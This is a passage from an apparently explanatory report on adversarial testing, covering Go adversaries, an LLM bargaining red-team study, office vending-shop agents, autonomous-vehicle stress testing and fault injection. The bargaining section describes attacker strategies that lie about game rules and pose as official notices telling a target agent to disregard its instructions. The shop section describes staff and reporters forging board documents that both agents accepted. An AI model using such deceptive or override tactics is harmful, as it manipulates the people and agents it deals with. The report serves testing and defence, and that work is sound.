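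The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Against the December 2023 version, an adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their nine rounds.

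They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents rather than a single copy of the same program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence from a different two-player setting. The researchers froze policies trained in several ways and trained a new opponent against each. Methods that use a population of opponents generally produced policies harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. The new opponents still learned to beat every policy more than half the time, so none was close to unexploitable.

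### Go programs since 2024

Newer networks combine convolutional and transformer layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested one such network on 24 games from the original ring adversary. The estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70.4% with a convolutional network to 23.9%. The combined network judges rings better, but those 24 games are a fixed attack, the kind that Tseng's team had already found easy to defend against. KataGo now has transformer networks too, which AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes as significantly stronger in ordinary analysis. However, the vulnerability to ring attacks never came from weakness in ordinary play, and a transformer-based program had already lost to a ring adversary.

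Two events in the summer of 2026 show that an AI system's strength in normal play can be a poor guide to how exploitable it is. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that in July Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. Many in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success. KataGo had 20 seconds a move. In the deciding game Shin avoided complicated fights and secured territory, which is normal good play.

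In August Ke Jie, a winner of eight world titles, said during a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game, even when the program started with nine extra stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes the remark, which was not backed by a test. It matches what the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team did three years earlier, when he used an exploit to win after giving the program nine stones. The best human player needed two extra stones to win narrowly by ordinary means.

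### An opponent that learns from profit

Language-model agents negotiate in words, so an opponent has far more possible moves than in Go. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search these moves without a list of known attacks or a judge to decide what counts as an attack. The attacker is a language model, GPT-5.2, whose strategy is a written set of instructions, and the target agent stays fixed.

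1. Write several variations of each current strategy.
2. Play a number of games with each variation against the target.
3. Score each variation by the attacker's average profit.
4. Keep the most profitable variations and discard the rest.
5. Repeat, then return the most profitable strategy.

The researchers kept four strategies at a time, wrote three variations of each and ran five rounds, so the search covered at most about 60 strategies for each target.

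In the main game, two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100 units. Each has a cost of 30, which it pays only if they agree. A player's *surplus* is its share minus its cost, so an even split gives each player 20, and any agreement gives them a combined surplus of 40. If they don't agree, both get zero.

The table shows average surpluses against six target models. "Before" means the attacker had its basic instructions, and "after" means it had the best strategy from the search. The last column shows the result of a defence.

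| Target | Attacker, before | Attacker, after | Target, after | Target, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

To get a surplus of 65, the attacker has to take 95 units. The target receives 5 and, after its cost of 30, ends up at −25. This goes beyond hard bargaining, because the target would have been better off refusing and getting zero, whatever the attacker did next.

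GPT-5.2 looks like the toughest target, but its surplus and the attacker's add up to 26, not 40, which suggests that only 13 of the 20 games ended in agreement. If so, the attacker averaged about 60 in those 13 games. GPT-5.2 was better than the others at refusing, but when it agreed, it did about as badly as most of them.

The same search worked in the other three games. In one, two players decide how much to contribute to a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. GPT-OSS-120B paid the full 100 and lost 30, while the attacker paid nothing. In another, the same model accepted an average of about 20 for a service that cost it 40.

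Many of the winning strategies relied on false information, such as a wrong account of how the game was scored or a made-up penalty for haggling. The researchers stress that the attacker mostly used negotiating tactics rather than the usual tricks for making a model ignore its instructions. The distinction is less clear in their own examples, several of which are written as official notices telling the target to disregard its earlier instructions. The targets had only brief instructions, so a company's agent with better ones might resist more of these strategies.

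### How firm are the bargaining results?

After each search, the researchers ran 20 new games with the best strategy. This avoids the optimiser's curse, which would have inflated that strategy's score in the search itself, but it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if someone ran the whole search again.

The 95% intervals printed beside the gains are also mislabelled. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gain is 44.5 but the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0, which fits the attacker's surplus after the search. For GPT-5.2, the interval is 25.3 to 52.9, again centred on the surplus. Subtracting the pre-search average of 20.25 gives a gain of roughly 5 to 33, without allowing for uncertainty in that average, so the gain for GPT-5.2 is quite uncertain. The other models' gains are far too large for the labelling mistake to matter.

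As a simple defence, the researchers gave each target the transcripts of the games in which it had lost the most, had it summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its instructions. Every target then had a positive average surplus against the same attacker, but these averages ranged from only 1.55 to 9.30, well short of the 20 that each target would get from an even split.

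As in Go, beating an old attacker is easier than beating a new one optimised against the current agent. *Profit is the Red Team* mentions preliminary evidence that the defended agents also did well against newly optimised attackers in most cases, but gives no figures. A minority needed more rounds of training. A company using this method should run a new search for attackers after every change to its agent and report the result.

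### A shop with customers who tried to exploit it

People were the opponents of an AI agent that ran a vending machine shop at Anthropic's office. In the project's first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, the agent was a version of the company's model Claude, and its customers were mostly Anthropic staff. They persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give away some items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost all of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

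For the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better tools for checking costs and added a second agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found it more useful to make the shop agent follow procedures, such as checking an item's price and delivery time before quoting for it.

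In a separate trial, the agent ran a shop in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern reported in December 2025 that journalists had persuaded it to cut all its prices to zero. The next version had a manager agent. A reporter responded with forged board documents suspending the manager's authority, and both agents accepted them. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

These customers found a way around the new safeguard without a search algorithm or a copy of the agent to practise on, which is evidence that an exploit can require little skill. But the losses in the trial are a poor guide to what an ordinary shop would suffer, because the customers knew it was an experiment, enjoyed trying to break it and risked nothing by doing so.

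### Failures among several optimisers

Systems can also harm one another when nobody is trying to exploit them. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (David Manheim, 2019) describes five types of failure. The grid examples here are invented.

- *Accidental steering*: several systems together change conditions in a way that at least one of them did not allow for. If every home battery charges at three in the morning because power is cheap then, the batteries create a new peak in demand.
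- *Coordination failure*: systems with compatible goals get in each other's way. Two grid operators might each plan to import the same spare power from a third.
- *Adversarial optimisation*: an opponent seeks out the conditions that the system handles badly, as the adversaries did in Go.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: an opponent supplies false evidence or holds back true evidence. A plant owner might report only its generator's good days.
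- *Goal co-option*: an opponent controls something that the system runs on or relies on, such as its price feed, and uses it to change what the system does.

The first two types need different tests from the rest. The new peak will never appear in a test with a single home battery, so the tester has to run many copies at once. Testing for coordination failure requires partners that behave differently from the system. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) illustrates this with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A policy trained with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with another copy, but 4.6 with a partner found by a search for difficult partners. In one example from that search, the policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, but its partner went the other way.

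### Are optimised opponents too strong?

A plant owner can't replay the same day thousands of times against a frozen copy of the scheduler, as the Go adversary could with KataGo. Critics can reasonably say that an opponent with that kind of access is stronger than any the system will meet, and the Go results give them some support. When the ring adversary played two other superhuman programs it had not trained against, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Keeping opponents from practising on a copy may therefore give substantial protection, at least against automated attacks.

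Some optimised opponents also have unrealistic goals. In a coin-collecting game that requires two players to cooperate, an adversary rewarded for lowering the score collected no coins. Every policy scored zero with it, so the test revealed nothing about any of them. The Overcooked search avoided this by allowing only partners whose behaviour would be the best choice with some other cook. Even with that restriction, the score dropped from 240 to 4.6. *Profit is the Red Team* avoids pointless sabotage by rewarding the attacker for its own profit instead of the target's loss.

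The objection is weaker where people have exploited a system without an automated adversary. Go players learned the ring attack and used it on programs that its inventors had not trained against, including the two that had mostly resisted the automated adversary. Office workers and journalists got free goods from a shop. In the bargaining experiment, 60 strategies were enough, and anyone who can pay for access to the target model could try that many. An optimised opponent can also be too weak, so its result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because the search may have missed a stronger opponent.

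A tester can deal with much of the disagreement by varying the opponent's budget and reporting the damage at each level. The operator can then compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker would earn. In the audit example, an owner who discovers that the operator always audits generator A gains $2,000 a day more than under the best random policy. That is $730,000 a year, which could pay for a long search.

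## Testing with scenarios and searching for failures

A search can also find failures that no opponent is trying to cause. Engineers who test aircraft systems and self-driving vehicles describe the situations a vehicle may encounter, then have a computer search for versions in which the vehicle crashes.

### The conditions a system is meant for

The *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate. A self-driving truck's domain might be divided highways with clear lane markings, at up to 105 km/h, in any weather except snow and thick fog. The grid scheduler's could be temperatures between −10 and 40 degrees with at most one generator out of service.

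The domain helps a tester decide which failures count against the system. If a truck slides off an icy road, the failure counts against the planner only if its domain includes ice. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) sets strict normal conditions for its tests. The vehicle has no mechanical faults, everyone else obeys the traffic rules, and the road has no temporary construction sites, although the last two conditions are violated every day on real roads.

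### From a description to a single test

Engineers commonly write scenarios at three levels of detail. In this invented example, a car cuts in ahead of a truck:

- The *functional scenario* describes the situation in words. A truck is travelling along a highway, and a slower car in the next lane moves into the truck's lane, close ahead.
- The *logical scenario* turns the description into parameters with ranges. The gap is 5 to 60 metres when the car enters the lane, the truck is 0 to 10 metres per second (m/s) faster than the car, the lane change takes 2 to 6 seconds, and the truck carries 0 to 20 tonnes.
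- The *concrete scenario* gives each parameter one value. The gap is 10 m, the truck is 10 m/s faster, the lane change takes 3 seconds, and the load is 10 tonnes.

A simulator can run only the concrete version. The logical version may also give a probability for each value, for example from traffic records.

Two quantities show roughly how hard a concrete test is. The *time to collision* is the gap divided by the difference in speed. The braking needed to avoid a crash is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap. Both assume the car keeps a steady speed.

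| Gap | Truck faster by | Time to collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5 m/s | 6 s | 0.4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 2 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 1 s | 5 m/s² |
| 5 m | 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² |

If the truck can brake at no more than 7 m/s², braking alone cannot prevent a crash in the last test, so a crash there is not evidence of how good its planner is.

### Coverage when parameters are continuous

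Coverage is the share of possible cases that a set of tests includes. It can reach 100% when each factor has a few fixed values, as in pairwise testing. A gap that can range from 5 to 60 m has infinitely many values, so testers divide the range into intervals and count those, and the coverage percentage then depends on how finely they divide it. With ten intervals for each of the four parameters, there are 10,000 combinations, and one test in each gives full coverage. If the tester then halves every interval, there are 160,000 combinations, and the same tests cover only 6% of them.

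To conclude anything about values between those tested, a tester needs an assumption about how the system behaves there. Suppose that changing the starting gap by up to 1 m never changes the truck's closest approach by more than 1 m. If the truck passes the tests at gaps of 20 and 22 m with 3 m to spare, it must pass at every gap in between with at least 2 m to spare. But a planner that switches abruptly from braking to changing lanes at 21 m could violate that assumption.

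Tests also need to cover a range of road layouts. Li, Sifakis and colleagues point out that Carla, a widely used driving simulator, has only two roundabouts in its ten built-in maps, so random routes seldom include one. They also warn against counting failures without checking for duplicates. One tool reported 52 accidents that involved only four distinct situations.

Even complete coverage would not give a system's success rate in real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers could both cover both animals, but one who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure 94% accuracy, and one who uses the opposite mix will measure 86%. With the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, accuracy would be 90.7%. A set of driving tests chosen for coverage or difficulty has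 the same problem, since it probably contains far more dangerous cut-ins than a truck meets in a normal week.

### An agent that chooses the disturbances

When failures are rare, most randomly chosen tests don't find any. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, faced this problem when testing ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the older TCAS. In one set of nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a version of ACAS X allowed a near-collision in only about one in 5,700.

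*Adaptive stress testing* replaces chance with a learning agent. At each step of a simulation, the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a pilot's next turn, and receives a reward:

- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at each step before the end
- *R*_E if the simulation ends in failure
- −*d* if it ends without one

Here *x* is the disturbance, *s* is the current state of the simulation and *p*(*x* | *s*) is the probability of that disturbance in that state. *R*_E is a fixed bonus, and *d* measures how far the simulation was from a failure, for example by the closest distance between two aircraft.

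Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among episodes that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely. The bonus has to be large enough for the agent to prefer an unlikely failure to a likely safe ending. The distance term helps before the agent has found any failure, because a narrow miss receives a higher reward than a wide one.

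### One episode, step by step

In the third test in the table, for example, the truck is 10 m behind the car and 10 m/s faster. Its planner brakes just hard enough to match the car's speed by the time it is 1 m behind, up to the maximum of 7 m/s². It measures the gap again every half second. The measurement is correct with probability 0.9, 2 m too long with probability 0.09 and 5 m too long with probability 0.01. The agent chooses which error occurs, and the bonus for a collision is 100.

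1. The agent adds 5 m and receives log 0.01 = −4.61. The truck measures 15 m and brakes at 3.6 m/s², when the true gap called for 5.6.
2. The gap is now 5.4 m. The agent adds 2 m and receives −2.41. The truck brakes at 5.2 m/s², though a correct measurement would have made it brake as hard as it could.
3. The gap is 2.0 m. The agent adds no error and receives −0.11. The truck brakes at its maximum of 7 m/s², but it now needs 7.9.
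4. The agent again adds no error and receives −0.11. The truck hits the car, and the agent receives 100.

The total is 92.8. If the agent had added 5 m at every step, the truck would have hit the car during the third step, for a total of 86.2. That sequence has a probability of one in a million, about 700 times lower than the sequence that scored 92.8. With no errors, the truck stops closing in with 1 m to spare, and the total is −1.4. An agent that learns from many such episodes will therefore move from safe endings to collisions, and then to collisions that need more likely errors.

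### What the search found in the air

Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a finished program and could not see its internal state. They let the agent choose the simulator's random seeds rather than the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the agent could return to a promising moment and try different continuations.

They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulations for each, and found near-collisions in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond to the first instruction. In 100 encounters among three aircraft, they found 25 near-collisions. Some of these exposed a design problem. ACAS X coordinated aircraft in pairs, so all three could receive conflicting messages and end up with the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on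 it.

The researchers started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the agent chose how the pilots flew, so these counts do not measure the risk of collision. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, so finding none there does not prove that ACAS X was safe.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the agent for making one fail while the other stayed safe. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 10 in which only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, it found 22 in which only TCAS failed. A grid operator could use the same method to test a new version of its scheduler and find days when the new version would cause a power cut and the old one would not.

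### A test on a commercial truck planner

Earlier tests of this method on self-driving vehicles mostly used simple driver models. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks, with funding from the trucking company Torc Robotics. In their simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck. The disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of the car's position, and a collision counts as failure.

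The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. For a car *x* metres ahead and *y* metres to the side, the standard deviations are:

- along the road: 0.02*x* + 1
- across the road: 0.00625*y* + 0.2

When the car is 50 m ahead, the standard deviation along the road is therefore 2 m.

Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with random simulation and with a search based on a *diffusion model*, a neural network that turns random noise into new examples through a series of small corrections. The diffusion search works in rounds:

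1. Draw 500 sequences of errors at random and simulate each one.
2. Keep the 30% that brought the truck closest to the car.
3. Train the diffusion model to generate sequences like those.
4. Generate 500 new sequences and train again on the most dangerous.

The table shows the results after training. A log-probability closer to zero means the errors were more likely. The computing time covers only this final test.

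| Method | Episodes | Ended in collision | Average log-probability | Cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | none | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion search | 300 | 3% (nine episodes) | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing produced collisions with little compute, but they were very similar. Once an agent finds a sequence that works, it can reliably keep earning the reward by repeating that sequence with small changes. The diffusion search found only nine collisions, but their causes were more varied and far more likely to occur. An engineer who wants a quick check for any weakness might prefer the agent, but those nine collisions would be more useful for deciding what to fix first.

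Hundreds of similar collisions are still useful if someone can work out what they have in common. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 of the agent's sequences into three patterns and calculated a typical sequence for each. When they replayed these sequences, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried. The patterns also showed that the method produced an unnecessary step. The agent first pushed the car's apparent position to the right, although it was the push to the left that caused the crash.

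### Why 94.6% is not a crash rate

The 94.6% measures how often a trained agent causes a crash when it can choose every sensor error. Errors in a real sensor are not aimed at causing a crash. With errors drawn at random from the same distribution, the same planner had no collisions in 2,000 episodes.

The figure also depends on how the researchers trained the agent. In their trial runs, the default settings produced collisions in 96% of episodes. Changing only the learning rate, which sets how far the agent adjusts after each batch of experience, could reduce this to 3%. The planner was identical in both cases. (Turning the results of a search into a real failure rate requires further steps, including a correction for how the search chose its cases.)

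Warner and colleagues chose the distribution of random errors as an upper limit on the errors that the truck's sensors may make. They did not measure a real sensor, because real sensor errors follow complicated distributions that are hard to establish. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay within the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

That argument is reasonable for the size of the errors but weaker for how long they last, because the formula treats each moment separately. If the errors are independent, the chance that 30 in a row fall on the same side is about one in 500 million, so random simulation would almost never include such a run. A badly calibrated sensor might produce such a run on every trip, even if each error were small. The absence of failures in 2,000 random episodes is therefore weak evidence about a sensor with a lasting bias.

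Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions from the diffusion search as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than its maximum of 7 m/s². They attributed the other five to the planner. Ten more episodes had no collision but came within 1.5 seconds of one.

A crash labelled "unavoidable" may have been avoidable earlier. In the worked episode, the truck needed 7.9 m/s² of braking by the third step, so this rule would label the crash unavoidable, yet correct measurements a second earlier would have prevented it. In the trucking study, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. An engineer should therefore check what the planner did earlier in all nine cases.

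### Tests that are too hard or too easy

Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that most methods of testing driving software are prone to two kinds of error. One is *false rejection*, which means blaming a vehicle for a crash it could not have prevented. They cite an analysis of AV-Fuzzer, a tool that controls other cars to provoke accidents. It found that those cars were responsible for 151 of 192 accidents. For another tool, DriveFuzz, the figure was 10 of 31, so the size of the problem varies considerably between tools.

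A *false acceptance* occurs when a vehicle passes a test by luck. Suppose a self-driving car is joining a main road while another car approaches the merge point at the same speed. If a crash requires both to be within 5 m of that point at the same moment, they can crash only if their starting distances from it differ by no more than 10 m. If the difference is larger, a self-driving car that ignored the traffic would still pass. The researchers therefore want tests that a vehicle fails unless it changes its speed.

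To avoid both errors, they calculate the hardest test that a vehicle could still pass. If the merging car needs 4 seconds to reach the merge point and the other car is travelling at 20 m/s, the other car must start at least 80 m away for the merge to be safe. A test at 80 m is therefore demanding but fair, while at 60 m the merging car should wait. The full calculation also allows for a stopped vehicle beyond the merge point.

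Li, Sifakis and colleagues call software *rational* if passing a hard test means that it will pass easier ones. If a rational autopilot merges safely when the gap is 80 m, a tester can conclude that it will also do so at 100 m. Five of the eight openly available autopilots they tested were not rational, including all four that use AI to go directly from sensor data to driving. After passing a harder test, each of these four crashed or broke a safety rule in some easier ones, in up to 7.3% of cases for one type of junction. The fifth, Apollo, also had such failures when changing lanes, and in 12.7% of merging tests it waited when it could safely have gone.

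Coverage also relies on what the researchers call *determinacy*, meaning that a car that completes a manoeuvre safely should be able to do so again when a test starts partway through. All eight autopilots lacked determinacy when accelerating, and seven lacked it when braking. Carla's autopilot, for instance, crossed a junction safely from a start at 5 m/s. When the researchers restarted the test from a point on that run, with the same speeds and positions, it accelerated more gently and crashed. Apollo needed 26 m more to stop when a test started at 27.5 m/s than it needed from the point where it reached 27.5 m/s while braking from 30 m/s.

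Without rationality and determinacy, an autopilot that passes one test may still fail similar tests. Li, Sifakis and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot give strong guarantees, and that developers should design autopilots to have both properties. They doubt that anyone can guarantee rationality in software that converts sensor data directly into driving actions.

### How testers can respond

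Better search methods can reduce false rejections. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) noticed this problem in simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Most of the collisions they found with the standard reward were not the car's fault. In one, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car.

The researchers changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had broken a set of driving rules, such as the requirement to brake hard enough once the distance became unsafe. In every collision found with the new reward, the car had broken the rules at some point, and in most it had broken them for more than a quarter of the simulation. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the reaction time and braking strength that the rules demand, and those choices affect which crashes count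 as the car's fault. In separate experiments, the researchers rewarded the agent for finding failures unlike its earlier ones.

The lack of rationality also matters less when testers search for failures than when they claim coverage. A tester can infer less from a pass because of it, but a collision that the planner could have avoided is a defect regardless of what happens in neighbouring cases.

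Commercial software may behave better than the eight open autopilots. In the trucking study, a simple driver model crashed in 40.1% of random simulations and the commercial planner in none. That result doesn't show that the commercial planner is rational. A company can check this by taking a test that its vehicle passes, making it easier in small steps and seeing whether the vehicle ever fails.

It is harder to justify limiting tests to the strict normal conditions. Other drivers do run stop signs, and a careful driver can sometimes avoid hitting them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues accept that abnormal conditions need testing, but leave that to other techniques, such as fault injection. A company could keep two sets of tests, using the fair ones to judge the software and the unfair ones to learn how bad the outcome is when someone else makes a mistake. Construction sites belong in the fair set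 for any vehicle that will encounter them.

### Waymo's cars and the closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closure incidents. It also voluntarily paused freeway rides in its other markets.

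Waymo already knew about the problem. According to The Washington Times (2026), its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix six times in April, and seven drove between the cones of lane closures in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a software update began on 16 June. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that California acted in November because the incursions had continued despite these steps.

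Paoletto writes that Waymo tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, and that its cars had driven on California highways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public. The incidents do not show whether Waymo had also simulated closures like these, but they illustrate several ways a library of scenarios can fall short.

A search for failures explores only the parameters that somebody has written down, so it may miss a situation altogether. For example, when officers hold back traffic, the road ahead of them can be empty and physically open. A search that varies gaps and speeds in a cut-in scenario will never produce this situation, however long it runs.

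A scenario library may include a situation but vary its parameters over too narrow a range. For example, the simulated lane closures might all have closely spaced cones across the whole lane, whereas a real closure can have gaps wide enough for a car to drive through.

Two familiar situations may also occur together. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives two possible causes of the defect. The cars could fail to recognise the construction zone, or they could wrongly give priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A test must combine a construction zone with another hazard to reveal the second cause.

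The specification may also be wrong. If only a collision counts as failure, a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything passes the test. An agent with the reward from the trucking study would receive a penalty for such an episode and learn to avoid similar ones. To find these failures, the tester has to specify that entering a closed lane is a failure.

A company that cannot fix a problem quickly can narrow the operational design domain. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service as an interim remedy after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, a defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The freeway suspension also narrows the domain, by removing a whole type of road.

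Narrowing the domain works best for conditions that an operator can check before a trip, such as a storm warning. A road crew can close a lane after the car has set off, so the car has to detect the change itself. Testers therefore need scenarios that begin inside the domain and end outside it, where the car passes the test if it stops safely or leaves the freeway. They should also turn each real incident into a logical scenario, with ranges for the cones, signs, lighting and traffic, because replaying only the recorded closure would check the repair against a single concrete test.

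## Testing with deliberate faults

Besides external problems, such as the closed lanes and careless drivers a vehicle encounters, faults can occur inside the system under test, as when a data feed stops updating or a software tool returns an error. Engineers introduce such faults on purpose to find out how the system responds.

### From fault to failure

Suppose the program that downloads weather forecasts for the grid scheduler crashes overnight. Engineers call the crash a *fault*. The scheduler still has yesterday's forecast of 27 degrees, but today will reach 35. This wrong value inside the system is an *error*. As in the earlier example, the scheduler plans for 950 MW, demand turns out higher, and 50 MW goes unserved, which is the *failure*.

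An error doesn't always cause a failure. If today were as cool as yesterday, the old forecast would do no harm. One system's failure can also be a fault in another system. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents and the tools they call.

### Choosing which faults to inject

A weather feed can go wrong in dozens of ways, so engineers need a method for deciding which ones to test.

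In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can fail and how each failure would affect the whole system. They commonly rate each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three ratings.

| Fault in the weather feed | Effect on the scheduler | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
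| No reply | Uses seasonal averages and alerts staff | 3 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| Fahrenheit instead of Celsius | Rejects the reading as out of range | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Yesterday's forecast | Plans for the wrong temperature | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |

The stale forecast scores far higher than the other faults, largely because it looks normal. The ratings are rough judgements, so their products are useful for ranking faults but little else. FMEA also assesses faults one at a time.

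A *fault tree* starts from the failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. A stale forecast causes a power cut on the small grid only if the feed is stale, the scheduler's check on the forecast's age misses it, and the temperature has changed enough to use up the spare 50 MW. If these events are independent and have probabilities of 1%, 20% and 10%, they coincide in 0.02% of hours, or just under two hours a year. If storms that change the temperature also disrupt the feed, making it stale in 10% of the hours with such a temperature change, the events coincide ten times as often. The tester can also use the tree to choose which days to test, because a stale forecast injected in steady weather would not cause a power cut even if the check missed it.

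*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers identify the harm to avoid and draw a diagram of what controls what. For each command, they ask whether it could cause harm if the controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it, stopped it too soon or continued it too long. Then they look for what could lead to each harmful case.

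On the small grid, failing to start generator C several hours before a hot evening is dangerous. Suppose the weather service publishes its forecast at six each morning, while the scheduler reads the latest forecast at five and accepts anything less than 24 hours old. The scheduler then plans from a forecast that is 23 hours old, and by its next run it may be too late to start C. Every part has worked as intended, so an FMEA could easily miss the problem.

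### A plan for the weather feed

Together, the three analyses give a tester enough to write a plan:

- *Fault*: replace today's temperature forecast with yesterday's. Half the runs keep the old time stamp, to test the age check. The other half carry today's, to show what happens if the check misses the problem.
- *Place*: the connection between the weather feed and the demand forecaster.
- *Days*: 20 recorded days on which the temperature rose at least five degrees from the day before, and 20 with little change.
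- *Duration*: one reading, occasional readings through the day, or every reading until someone intervenes.
- *Comparison*: the same 40 days with no fault.
- *Specification*: no unserved demand, and an alert early enough to start C.

That makes 240 runs with faults and 40 without. Another 40 runs should keep every part working but publish the forecast an hour after the scheduler runs instead of an hour before, which covers the case that STPA found.

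### Where faults go in and how long they last

Testers usually inject faults where one component passes something to another, because they can then leave both components unchanged. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that injects faults into tool calls, calls to the language model and messages between agents. It can delay a tool's reply, garble it or report that the tool is missing. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes altering one tool's reply while holding all the others fixed, which makes the cause of a change in the system's behaviour clearer.

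Small faults can have large effects later in a run. When Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single model call by one second, a simple two-agent system finished about 1.05 seconds later on average. ChatDev, in which several agents write software together, finished 48 seconds later on average, with a median of 14 seconds. The exact ratio of added time to injected delay is uncertain because agents' running times vary even without faults, and dividing by a delay as short as one second magnifies that variation.

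How long a fault lasts matters as much as where it occurs. A *permanent* fault, such as an expired password, lasts until someone fixes it. A *transient* fault, such as a dropped connection, clears by itself. An *intermittent* fault comes and goes, as when a server fails whenever it is busy. Retrying often works for a transient fault but only wastes time on a permanent one. An intermittent fault is awkward to test because a successful retry can make the problem seem to be gone.

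### Faults in a running system

A test environment rarely reproduces everything about the real one, so *chaos engineering* injects faults into live systems. Netflix popularised the practice with a program that switched off the company's servers at random.

Engineers first choose a measure of normal service, such as the share of requests that succeed, and predict that it will stay normal during a particular fault. They inject the fault into a small part of the system and compare that part with the rest. To limit the damage, they expose few users, keep staff on hand to reverse the change, and set a threshold at which the experiment stops automatically.

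A grid operator can't risk a blackout in a test. It could start with a second copy of the scheduler that receives live data and the stale forecast but has no connection to the generators. It might later give the stale forecast to the real scheduler in mild weather, with C already running. These precautions remove some of the conditions identified in the fault tree as necessary for failure, so a success in mild weather is weak evidence that the scheduler would cope in a heatwave.

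Research on AI agents has adopted the term "chaos engineering" more than the practice. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies chaos engineering to agents, but in simulated tasks such as booking travel. Iannillo and colleagues intend their tool for testing before deployment. The tool injects no faults by default, and it labels the faults it creates so that people reading the logs can distinguish them from real ones.

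### Two studies that seem to disagree

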